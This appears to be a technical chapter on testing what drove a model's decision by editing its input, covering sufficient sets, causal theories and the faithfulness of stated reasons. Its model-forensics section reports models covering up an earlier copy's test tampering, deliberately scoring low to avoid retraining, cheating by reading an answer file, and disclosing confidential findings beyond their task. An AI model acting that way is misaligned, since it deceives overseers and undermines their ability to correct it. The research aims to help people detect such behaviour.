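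Vakilian and colleagues compare the model's predictions from the last 32 tokens with those from the full text, and label a position as dependent on distant context if the two differ by more than a set amount. This identified 80% to 90% of the positions that needed more than the recent text, and wrongly labelled fewer than 10% of the others. The check adds one short run per token, which increases computing time by about 6% to 8% for a text of 6,000 tokens. A tester could use it to find the few words in a long answer that depend on distant material, and run the computationally intensive ablations only for those.

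## How a sufficient set can mislead about what drove a decision

A tester who has found a small sufficient set, in a short payment description or a 300-page contract, will be tempted to conclude that it drove the decision. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The model makes this decision when it receives only this set.
2. The original input contained this set.
3. Therefore, this set drove the original decision.

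A shortened input can be enough to produce a decision even if the model relied on other text when it made that decision on the full input. Similarly, a visitor may have a key that fits the front door without having used it, because the door may have been unlocked or someone may have opened it from inside.

### Sets that make no sense to a reader

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues shortened inputs with a procedure called *input reduction*. Like the SIS search, it repeatedly deletes the word whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, but it stops before the prediction changes. They estimated the drops in confidence from gradients to save time, and used beam search to look for the shortest inputs that kept the prediction.

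One model answered questions about short passages. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

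The researchers gave crowd workers either the original or the reduced versions of 200 examples per task, all of which the model had answered correctly. The table shows the workers' accuracy. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Task | Original input | Reduced input | Reduced input after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
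| Pairs where one sentence follows from the other (SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Pairs that contradict each other (SNLI) | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Pairs with neither relation (SNLI) | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Questions about an image (VQA) | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

On most tasks, workers showed no clear preference between a reduced input and one with the same number of words removed at random.

The last column shows the effect of further training that taught the models to be unsure about reduced inputs. It maximises this sum:

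Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first term rewards correct answers y on complete inputs x. In the second, x̃ is a reduced input and H is the *entropy* of the model's output, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. After this training, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and accuracy on complete questions stayed about the same. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this benefit. Like other methods that require retraining, this one doesn't help someone auditing a model already in use.

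Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used the SIS search to rank the pixels of small photos, then masked all but the top 5%. One network was about 92.5% accurate on both the complete photos and the masked ones. Four people who classified 100 of the masked photos averaged 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers call this *overinterpretation*, which means that a model finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

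They argue that the remnants contain real patterns in the data. New networks trained only on remnants were about 92% to 95% accurate on the remnants of unseen photos, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. This comparison may overstate the case, because a network that had seen the whole photo chose the pixels in each remnant, and its choice could encode the label.

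Carter and colleagues see a nonsensical set as an accurate report about a bad model rather than a bad explanation, though this is debatable. They argue that if a model relies on nonsense, a faithful method should return nonsense, and a method biased toward sensible-looking explanations will give users false confidence. Some of their sets for larger photos support this view. The set for a giant panda included bamboo, and the set for a pizza was mostly the outline of the plate and the table behind it. An overseer would want to know about plausible shortcuts like these.

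The word "did" is harder to defend as an explanation. It occurs in questions with all sorts of answers, so it can't be what led the model to this one. Feng and colleagues left the passage about Tesla in place throughout, and the model might have given the same answer to an empty question. Their example about two American football teams is more informative. Input reduction first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?". The model's confidence in the right answer stayed at about 90%, although the passage also described where the other team had practised. The question was still almost intact, so this is good evidence that the model relied little on the team's name. Later deletions produced questions such as "Where did practice Super ?", from which an overseer can learn much less about how the model handles normal questions.

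Current language models also tolerate broken text. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) found in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* that deleting words from a prompt until it looked like gibberish often improved results. One instruction, cut down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", raised a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. Deleting words in a different order led to different prompts, some much better than others. The study measured accuracy over whole datasets, so it doesn't show how often the sufficient set for a single decision would be nonsense.

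If a person can't make the decision from the set alone, there is reason to doubt that the set shows what drove the model's decision. Testing the set on a second model doesn't resolve that doubt. When Alfageeh and colleagues shortened worked examples, the shortest version, about 29 tokens long, averaged less than 50% accuracy on the other five models, while one of about 90 tokens averaged 97%. But Feng and colleagues' reduced sentence pairs produced the same prediction from a second model 81% of the time, whether or not the pairs made sense.

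A better check is to add the suspicious part to complete inputs that normally get a different decision. If adding bamboo to photos of other bears makes the classifier more likely to answer "panda", bamboo affects its decisions in normal use. If adding an odd phrase from a payment description to ordinary payments has no effect, the phrase was probably sufficient only because the rest of the text was missing.

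### Several sets that would each have been enough

Suppose the payment description did not include sentence D, the director's approval. The other three sentences total 6 points, and the probability of a flag is 0.98. Removing A lowers it to 0.73, and removing either B or C lowers it to 0.92. The model still flags the payment in each case, so no single sentence is necessary. The sets {A} and {B, C} are each sufficient, and a tester who found only one of them might conclude that it alone drove the decision.

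*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard philosophical example of such a case, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the rocks hit it together. By the *but-for test*, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither counts as a cause. Most people find this absurd, and several theories of causation try to avoid this result.

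J. L. Mackie described a cause as an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Sentence B fits this description because it can't produce a flag alone but is an essential part of {B, C}, which is one of the sets that can. *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations for Decision Making* (2013) includes a further requirement, that every minimal sufficient condition without the supposed cause was absent at the time. B fails this requirement because A was present, and A fails it because B and C were. With that requirement, Mackie's account doesn't identify a cause here either.

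The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped the requirement. Under his *NESS test*, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that were actually present. A passes as the only member of {A}, and B and C pass as members of {B, C}, so all three are causes. The test suits legal cases in which two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, and both people who started the fires are responsible.

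Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same answer in a different way. Roughly, they ask whether the outcome would depend on something if certain other facts were different. If B were missing, the flag would depend on A, so A is a cause. If A were missing, the flag would depend on both B and C, so they are causes too. Halpern's 2015 version allows the other facts to be held only at their actual values. It treats {A, B} and {A, C} as joint causes, because removing either pair leaves a single sentence worth 1.5 points, which is not enough for the flag. For a model whose input sentences can vary independently, these joint causes are the same as the contrastive explanations in the section on proofs.

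*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency and proves that they coincide when the inputs do not influence one another. A tester can delete any sentence without changing the rest, but the facts they describe may be connected. For example, a supplier might have no purchase order because it registered only last week. An explanation of what the model did with the text can therefore be poor advice for a supplier that wants to avoid a flag.

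None of these accounts supports the claim that {A} alone drove the decision, and none can show how the model combined the sentences. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's rock, which would otherwise have broken the bottle, flies through the space where the bottle was. This is called *preemption*. A model might likewise stop weighing the supplier's details once it reads that there is no purchase order. Another model might weigh all the sentences together and still make the same decision as the first model on each of the sixteen subsets. Rerunning the two models on parts of the input could not distinguish them.

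Preemption occurs inside language models. Mueller notes that researchers have found components that take over when another component is disabled. But he wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he expected the effects of several causes to add up more often than to be truly redundant. When effects add up, removing one cause changes the model's confidence even if the decision stays the same. In the payment without D, removing A lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.73, which a tester who recorded only "flag" or "no flag" would miss.

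The simplest check is to remove the reported set and test the rest, as SIS does to look for further sets. The SIS example showed that this check can miss {B, C} because of D. Mueller recommends testing combinations as well as single parts, and also adding a suspected cause to an input that lacks it. For example, adding A to an otherwise empty description produces a flag.

When there are several sets, the tester also has to choose which to report. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue that a good explanation depends on what its reader already believes. An auditor who already knows that the company flags payments without purchase orders would learn little from {A} but more from {B, C}, which shows that the model can also flag a payment with a purchase order when the supplier is new and foreign.

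### Evidence on the other side

The set {A} also misleads when the description includes the director's approval (D). An auditor who hears that a missing purchase order was enough may expect the model to flag every payment without one, but the model doesn't flag a payment when given only A and D. In the original payment, A also needed B or C to outweigh the approval.

Like the sufficiency score, a search for a minimal set favours one-sided explanations, because it discards D and any other evidence that only counts against the decision.

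The tester can find such counterweights by restoring the omitted sentences to {A} one at a time. Adding B or C raises the probability to 0.92, but adding D lowers it to 0.27 and removes the flag. Two weaker counterweights could each leave the flag in place but remove it together, so the tester should also restore counterweights as a group. The group should contain the sentences whose removal from the full description raises the probability. Here that is only D, whose removal raises it from 0.88 to 0.98.

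The tester can then add supporting sentences until the model flags the input again. {A, B, D} reaches 0.62, so the explanation could be "no purchase order and a new supplier, despite the director's approval". {A, B, D} isn't a minimal sufficient set, but it describes the decision better than {A} does.

Darwiche and Ji work with a more compact description, the *complete reason*, which is one logical formula for why a model made a decision. Every prime-implicant explanation can be read off from it. For the full payment, where each sentence may be present or absent, the complete reason for the flag is:

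A and (B or C)

If the description had never included D, and D could not appear in it, the formula would be:

A or (B and C)

A tester looking only for minimal sufficient sets under deletion would find {A} and {B, C} in both cases. The first formula leaves out D but shows that A needed support. A decision can have exponentially many prime-implicant explanations and still have a short complete reason. For models in a suitable logical form, such as decision trees, a computer can find the formula quickly. No such shortcut exists for a large language model. With four sentences, though, a tester could write the formula by running the model on all sixteen subsets.

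In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) measured how missing counter-evidence affects Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They joined pairs of short texts with different sentiments and put 900 tokens of neutral filler between them. When both texts fit within the model's length limit, its answer matched the first in 71% of cases and the second in 28%. When the limit cut off the second text, the answer matched the first in 84%. A test that kept only the first text would therefore overstate how often that text decided the answer.

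Even irrelevant text can weaken the effect of relevant text on a decision. Across five kinds of question, Laya was right 79% of the time when it was given only the relevant text. Adding 800 tokens about matters such as room bookings and badge rules lowered this to 52%, although the added text contained no evidence for any answer. A set that is sufficient alone may therefore have too little influence to produce the same decision in a long document. A tester can check this by padding the set with neutral text until it is as long as the original input.

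### Decisions that need no evidence

For the payment model's default decision, "no flag", the smallest sufficient set is empty. A larger sufficient set can mislead a tester who hasn't checked the empty one. Suppose the tester keeps only sentence B, which says that the supplier registered last week, and the model doesn't flag the payment. B counts towards a flag, but too weakly to change the default, so the tester would be wrong to conclude that the recent registration led the model not to flag the payment.

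Real models have strong defaults. Khan and T gave Laya documents containing only office filler and asked it to choose their sentiment from three options. Laya chose the same answer for 91% of the documents, and a version with further training chose one answer every time. The two versions had different defaults, so a tester can't assume that a default survives retraining. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some language models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

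A model's confidence does not reliably show whether it saw the relevant text. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not the relevant text was within its length limit. If a company accepted only answers with at least 0.9 confidence, it would still accept 17% of the answers Laya gave without the relevant text, and 71% of those accepted answers would be wrong.

As with long contexts, the tester should first run the model on an empty input. The tester should also try irrelevant text of about the original length, because the model's default decision may be different there. If the decision stays the same in both runs, the tester should ask what would have changed it. For example, the model doesn't flag the payment described only by A and D, but it does if D is removed or if B or C is added. The decision therefore depended on the director's approval and on the absence of other warning signs,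 but the smallest sufficient set shows neither.

Absent information is hard to find because a tester can't delete a sentence that isn't there. Suppose a second company's model flags every payment unless the description mentions a purchase order. Given only sentences B and C, the model flags the payment, and it still does so if the tester deletes B, C, or both. It flags the payment because the description doesn't mention a purchase order, but neither sentence points out that omission. The first company's model is easier to explain only because sentence A states that the purchase order is missing.

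*What is Missing?* (2026) studies the same problem inside neural networks, where a component can respond to the *absence* of a concept. Standard methods look for evidence in favour of the predicted answer, so they can't highlight something the input doesn't contain. The paper's remedy is to search for evidence *against* the answer in inputs where the concept is present. The second company's auditor could do this by taking a payment that the model did not flag and removing the mention of a purchase order, which would make the model flag it. The auditor could then add a purchase order to the payment that was originally flagged and confirm that the flag disappears.

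This takes some luck or knowledge of the task, because no one can list everything a text could have mentioned. Comparing flagged and unflagged payments at least narrows the search to things the company's descriptions sometimes contain.

### The same answer by another route

A model can use different evidence on a shortened input and still make the same decision. Suppose a language model screens payments and has learned that payments without purchase orders usually go to new suppliers. On the full description, it might flag the payment because B and C describe a new foreign supplier. Given only A, which says there is no purchase order, it might infer that the supplier is new and flag the payment for that reason. {A} would then pass the sufficiency test, even though the model did not need A to flag the full description.

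In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found clear cases of this kind of substitution. They asked models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without providing the images. The models often described an image anyway and answered from that description, without mentioning that the image was missing. On six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. A sufficiency test would show that the question alone was often enough for the right answer, but not whether the model used the image when it had one.

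*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. Many questions hint strongly at their answers, so a model can do almost as well in training by ignoring the image as by using it. When the image is missing, the model in effect invents one from the question. The invented image tends to contain something noteworthy, because people usually ask about images that have something to see. A similar bias could affect an audit, because asking whether to flag a payment may itself suggest that something is wrong with it.

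The removal rule may affect how the model reaches its decision. Asadi and colleagues compared leaving the image out without telling GPT-5.1 with saying it was missing and asking for a guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told. A placeholder such as "[unknown]" could have a similar effect, because it also indicates that something is missing. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that language models can also fall back on stored knowledge when they have little evidence.

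The other route may involve good reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice exams. All 12 did better than chance, and GPT-5 was right 56% of the time on school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes guessed the missing question and then answered it. Among the models studied in detail, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

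Balepur and colleagues conclude that success on part of an input does not always indicate a flaw in the model or the test. That seems right, and it makes sufficiency harder to interpret, because a more capable model can reconstruct more of what the tester removed. The answer options alone were sufficient for many decisions, but a model that also had the question would not have needed to guess it.

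Comparing a model's reasoning on the full and shortened inputs may reveal that it reached its decision differently. The researchers treat such reasoning as "soft evidence", even though it passed several faithfulness checks. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real and imagined images, so reading them would not have helped. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead looks for a difference in the model's internal state. It labels its examples by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. These labels are approximate because a model could use the image when it has one and still guess the same answer without it.

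A tester who can only rerun the model should try replacing the removed text with real alternatives as well as deleting it. If a model uses images, its answers to the same question should change with the image, even if it can answer well without one. For the payment, the tester would keep A and add sentences about a long-established supplier with a domestic bank account. These sentences rule out the assumption that the supplier is new. If the model still flags the payment, the missing purchase order is enough without that assumption. If it doesn't, the assumption may have produced the flag in the first test, or the new sentences may count as evidence against flagging the payment. Testing with neutral facts about the supplier, such as its postal address, helps separate these possibilities.

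Changing the input so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer can also help. One of Balepur and colleagues' exam questions asked which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle.

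## What overseers learn by editing a model's input

Swapping a car engine for a gas stove in the input tests one guess about what a model relied on. An overseer often gets such guesses from the model itself, because many systems return a short list of reasons with each decision. A company may use those reasons to find errors or to choose which decisions a person should check, so it matters whether edits to the input confirm them.

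### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, researchers at the bank BNY tested such lists on two tasks with synthetic data. In the advisor task, a model read 18 facts about a client, such as age, savings and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the prompt task, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules.

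The model also had to choose from a fixed list the three factors that most influenced its output, and rank them. It was told to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it. The study included eight models, counting GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four. The others were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

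The researchers then measured necessity and sufficiency for one factor at a time. If M is the model, x the input, y the original output and f a factor, the scores are:

PN(f) = share of runs in which M(x with only f changed) ≠ y

PS(f) = share of runs in which M(x with only f kept) = y

PN is the necessity score and PS is the sufficiency score. To measure PN in the advisor task, the researchers replaced one fact with the most different valid value, for example changing the youngest age band to the oldest. To measure PS, they kept one fact and replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]". In the prompt task, they deleted one risky passage to measure PN and all the others to measure PS. They used 100 inputs per task and ran each altered input three times.

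| Average over the eight models | Advisor task | Prompt task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Responses in which an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses in which an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 means the model listed its three factors in the measured order, and swapping two adjacent factors lowers the correlation to 0.5. The stated orders therefore contain some information, but an overseer couldn't rely on them for an individual decision.

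The difference between 58.1% and 8.9% is partly due to how many factors the models could overlook. There are 816 ways to choose three facts from 18, so a model that guessed would almost never name the strongest three. A prompt had at most four risky passages, so there was little to omit. Higher reasoning effort also reduced omissions. For GPT-5.4, the share of advisor responses that omitted a more sufficient fact fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting.

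A model's choice of which factors to cite could still mislead a reviewer. Models cited jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score. In the advisor task, the three cited facts had an average sufficiency score of 0.26, the same as the three strongest uncited facts.

These averages don't show whether the three cited facts would have been enough together, because the researchers tested each fact alone. If the payment model always gives its more probable answer, sentence A scores 1 on both measures, and B, C and D score 0. B and C would then score no higher than the director's approval, although together they are enough for a flag.

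The researchers also compared ways of changing a client fact, using Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Replacing a fact with the most different value changed the choice of advisor in 62%, 44% and 32% of runs for the facts that the models had ranked first, second and third. Replacing it with "[UNKNOWN]" changed the choice in 53%, 34% and 25% of runs. The percentages differ, but the order of the facts is the same with both methods.

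The results were less reassuring in the prompt task, where replacing a risky passage with a differently worded one of the same kind still changed the risk score in about 31% of runs, whether the model had ranked that risk first or third. Replacing the top-ranked passage with a different kind of risk changed the score in 71% of runs. Some of the measured necessity therefore seems to come from wording or random variation. An overseer can estimate these effects by making harmless edits and rerunning the original input.

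### Whether a model's reasons help people predict it

The BNY results could suggest that overseers should ignore stated reasons, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found them useful for prediction. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar case, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

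normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations produced a gain, ranging from 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% may be impossible because models sometimes change their answers at random. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even perfect knowledge of its usual answers would give a gain of only 78%, compared with the 36% they measured.

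Some explanations were badly wrong. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

This test takes similar cases from existing datasets, whereas SCSuff has the model invent inputs that fit its explanation. These cases differ from the original in at most two facts, so this is closer to a test of necessity than of sufficiency. Changing two facts can still reveal a second sufficient set. A predictor who knows only that the missing purchase order mattered would expect no flag once sentences A and D are gone, but the payment model would still flag the payment because B and C remain.

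A model can also propose the edit itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to change a text as little as possible so that their own decision would change. This tests whether the edited words were necessary for the decision. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify the key evidence first led to edits that matched human judgements better but changed the model's decision less often. An overseer who judged the edits by reading them would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

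### Training models to name what they relied on

If models don't reliably report what influenced their answers, developers can try to train them to do so. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, studied questions that came with outside information, such as a user's suggested answer. They call the information *influential* if the model gives the suggested answer with it but rarely without it. To check, they remove the information and run the model four more times. They count the information as influential if the suggested answer appears in at most one of those runs, and as not influential if it appears in three or four. They discard cases where it appears in two.

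Eleven leading models were poor at reporting such influence in their final answers. Nine of them acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. No model scored above 0.66 on *balanced accuracy*, which accounts for both kinds of error and is 0.5 for guessing.

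The training method CREDIT uses the reruns to correct only the last line of the model's response, where it states what it relied on, and then trains the model on the corrected responses. After training, four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.80 before. On cases where the answer agreed with the user's suggestion, so agreement alone could not show whether the model had relied on it, the three main models scored 0.69 to 0.82.

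How well a model reported what influenced it depended on what the training covered. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, dropping from 0.72 to 0.53. Training a model to acknowledge suggestions in its private reasoning also didn't carry over to the answer that the user sees, where the model scored 0.50, compared with 0.74 in its reasoning.

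CREDIT's labels test only whether a source is necessary, so they can mislead when an answer is overdetermined. If either of two documents would be enough for an answer, both would get the label "not influential", and the model would learn to say that it relied on neither. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several sources, but those sources disagreed, so this problem did not come up. Adding a run with each source alone would identify cases where either one is enough.

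In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed the decision. Checking whether the insertion changed the decision is another test of necessity. After training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Models trained only to *predict* whether an insertion would change the decision learned to do so, but still left it out of their explanations. When the insertion was a user's opinion, training on random words helped only one of the two models, and only slightly.

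### Why a model disclosed a surveillance contract

Investigating worrying behaviour has higher stakes, because the same action can come from confusion or from something more serious. *Model forensics* is the attempt to find out why a model acted as it did. In 2026, Aditya and Gerson investigated several such cases, mostly by editing prompts and files.

In one of them, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. While reading the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using the product to surveil an ethnic minority. The instructions did not cover disclosure, but the model added its concerns to the email in 65% of runs.

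The table shows how often it did so after various changes.

| Change to the prompt or files | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Sentence about the automated workflow removed | 51% |
| Review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Company works in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
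| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single factor. The smaller drops from the changes about investors and the law are only suggestive by themselves, because with about 100 runs of each version, the margin of error for a difference would be about 13 percentage points.

Some factors had a clear effect only after stronger ones were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden had no clear effect in the original version. In a version without several other motives, including signs that the email was misleading, the same change lowered disclosure from 19% to 3%. Aditya and Gerson suggest that the country mattered once the model no longer had the misleading email as a reason to disclose.

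Percentages near 0 or 100 can distort such comparisons, so it is safer to make them in logits, as ContextCite does. Moving the company to Sweden had an effect of about 0.3 logits in the original version and 2.0 in the reduced one, so the difference seems real, though a rate as low as 3% is hard to measure precisely.

When the model had to justify its changes to the email, its reasons differed from what the edits showed. It mentioned protecting investors in every run with disclosure, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives instead, it most often put human rights first, which matches the result of the edits. An overseer who counted how often each reason appeared would have been wrong about which mattered most.

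Changing the email's recipient came closer to a sufficiency test, because it left the whole legal review in place. The model disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when writing to the board, but in only 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. So even the full account of the surveillance was not enough to make the model disclose its concerns to every recipient. The model disclosed most often to people who were about to make a financial decision.

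### Two facts that worked together

Another case shows why it helps to vary two factors at once. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making the questions easier so that the developers would not use such models in autonomous weapons. When a form at the end asked whether the model had seen anything suspicious, R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

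When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4%. When the earlier copy had changed the questions for fun, R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. The author of the note and the reason for the tampering each had little effect without the other, as with sentences B and C in the payment description. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was trying to act consistently with its earlier self, and passages in its reasoning support this. Removing "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note also made R1 much more likely to report the tampering.

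An edit can fail to change what the investigator intended. In a third case, R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would lead to retraining instead of deployment. It did so in 60.5% of runs, apparently because it inferred that the developers wanted a low score. Adding a sentence stating that the developers wanted to measure its full ability lowered the rate only to 34.9%, and R1 often explained the sentence away in its reasoning. More thorough edits lowered the rate to 4.2%. If the investigators had stopped at the first edit, they could have blamed much of the behaviour on self-preservation.

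An edit can also change more than intended. In a number-guessing task, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs by opening the file that contained the answer. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious test lowered this to 56.5%. But it also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which may have encouraged cheating. The drop therefore probably understates the effect of no longer presenting the task as a test.

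For these reasons, Aditya and Gerson recommend reading the model's reasoning before and after each edit, and they look for agreement between several kinds of evidence. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper covering six such environments, uses the same standard because nobody knows the true cause in advance.

### Running thousands of investigations

Investigations like these take a lot of human work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated much of it with CHIVE, a pipeline from Anthropic and its fellows programme. It has four steps:

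1. Run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate model judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a 50-line program. It misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggested a range also caused the error, while neutral names prevented it.

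These experiments mostly test necessity, since they change one part of a prompt and leave the rest. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15. The gap between the two limits is reasonable because, with 30 responses to each version, the margin of error for a difference can reach 25 points. A full investigation costs one or two dollars with a leading model.

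The researchers used the results to test three tools that read a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. Two of the tools describe activations in words, and the third breaks them down into features with short labels. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the prompt and response alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit from the tools either.

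The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the first caused the second. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This weakens the evidence for some claims in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards to study questions that are hard to test with edits, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something.

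Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools useful, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. They also recommend stating what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. Most behaviours in their test were simple, so the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones, but their failure on simple behaviours is not encouraging.

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Two models learned to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. In a separate test with two small models, each learned as well from data about the other as from data about itself. The researchers so far found no sign that a model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks.

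In other studies, however, models did better than outside models at explaining or judging their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had made the same decision. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger difference for Qwen3.6-27B, which was trained, partly with edits like CHIVE's, to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. The observer's score is how often it rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent case. It averaged 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript.

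Two larger outside models scored only 0.684 and 0.647 after the same training. This supports privileged access, but both did worse than the outside model that had received no such training, so the training may have suited them badly. The evaluation also mainly tested whether the model had misbehaved, and it provides little evidence about which part of the input was responsible. An overseer still has to edit the input to find that out.

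### Keeping only the suspected cause

Most of these investigations remove or change one part of the input and leave the rest, which shows what would have prevented the behaviour in that case. Before deciding how to respond, an overseer also needs to know what could produce the behaviour elsewhere. A test that keeps only the suspected cause can show this.

In the funding email example, disclosure fell from 65% to 35% when the ethical content was removed, but two quite different models could produce this result. If the ethical content were the only motive left, one model would still disclose in 60% of runs, while the other would disclose in 15% because its disclosure also depends on a worried investor or a sign that the email is misleading. The company could expect the first model to raise ethical concerns in many other tasks, and the second to do so only in situations much like this one.

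To find out, an investigator would keep the task, the recipient and the ethical content, and replace everything else that might matter with ordinary business content. This would keep the files realistic, whereas blank pages or a nearly empty folder might make the model suspect a test. Aditya and Gerson found such suspicions in fewer than 10% of runs and excluded those runs, but the share could rise as more of the context is removed.

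Six factors stand out in this case: the ethical content, the risk to investors, doubts about the law, the automated workflow, the misleading email and the country. Testing each one alone 30 times would take 180 runs. Testing all 64 combinations 30 times each would reveal every minimal sufficient set among the six, but it would take 1,920 runs, which is a lot for an agent that reads several files each time. An investigator with less time could test single factors first and then pairs, guided by the model's stated reasons or the passages it cites with semantic markers. The investigator should also test factors missing from those reasons, since the BNY study found that models often leave out a stronger factor.

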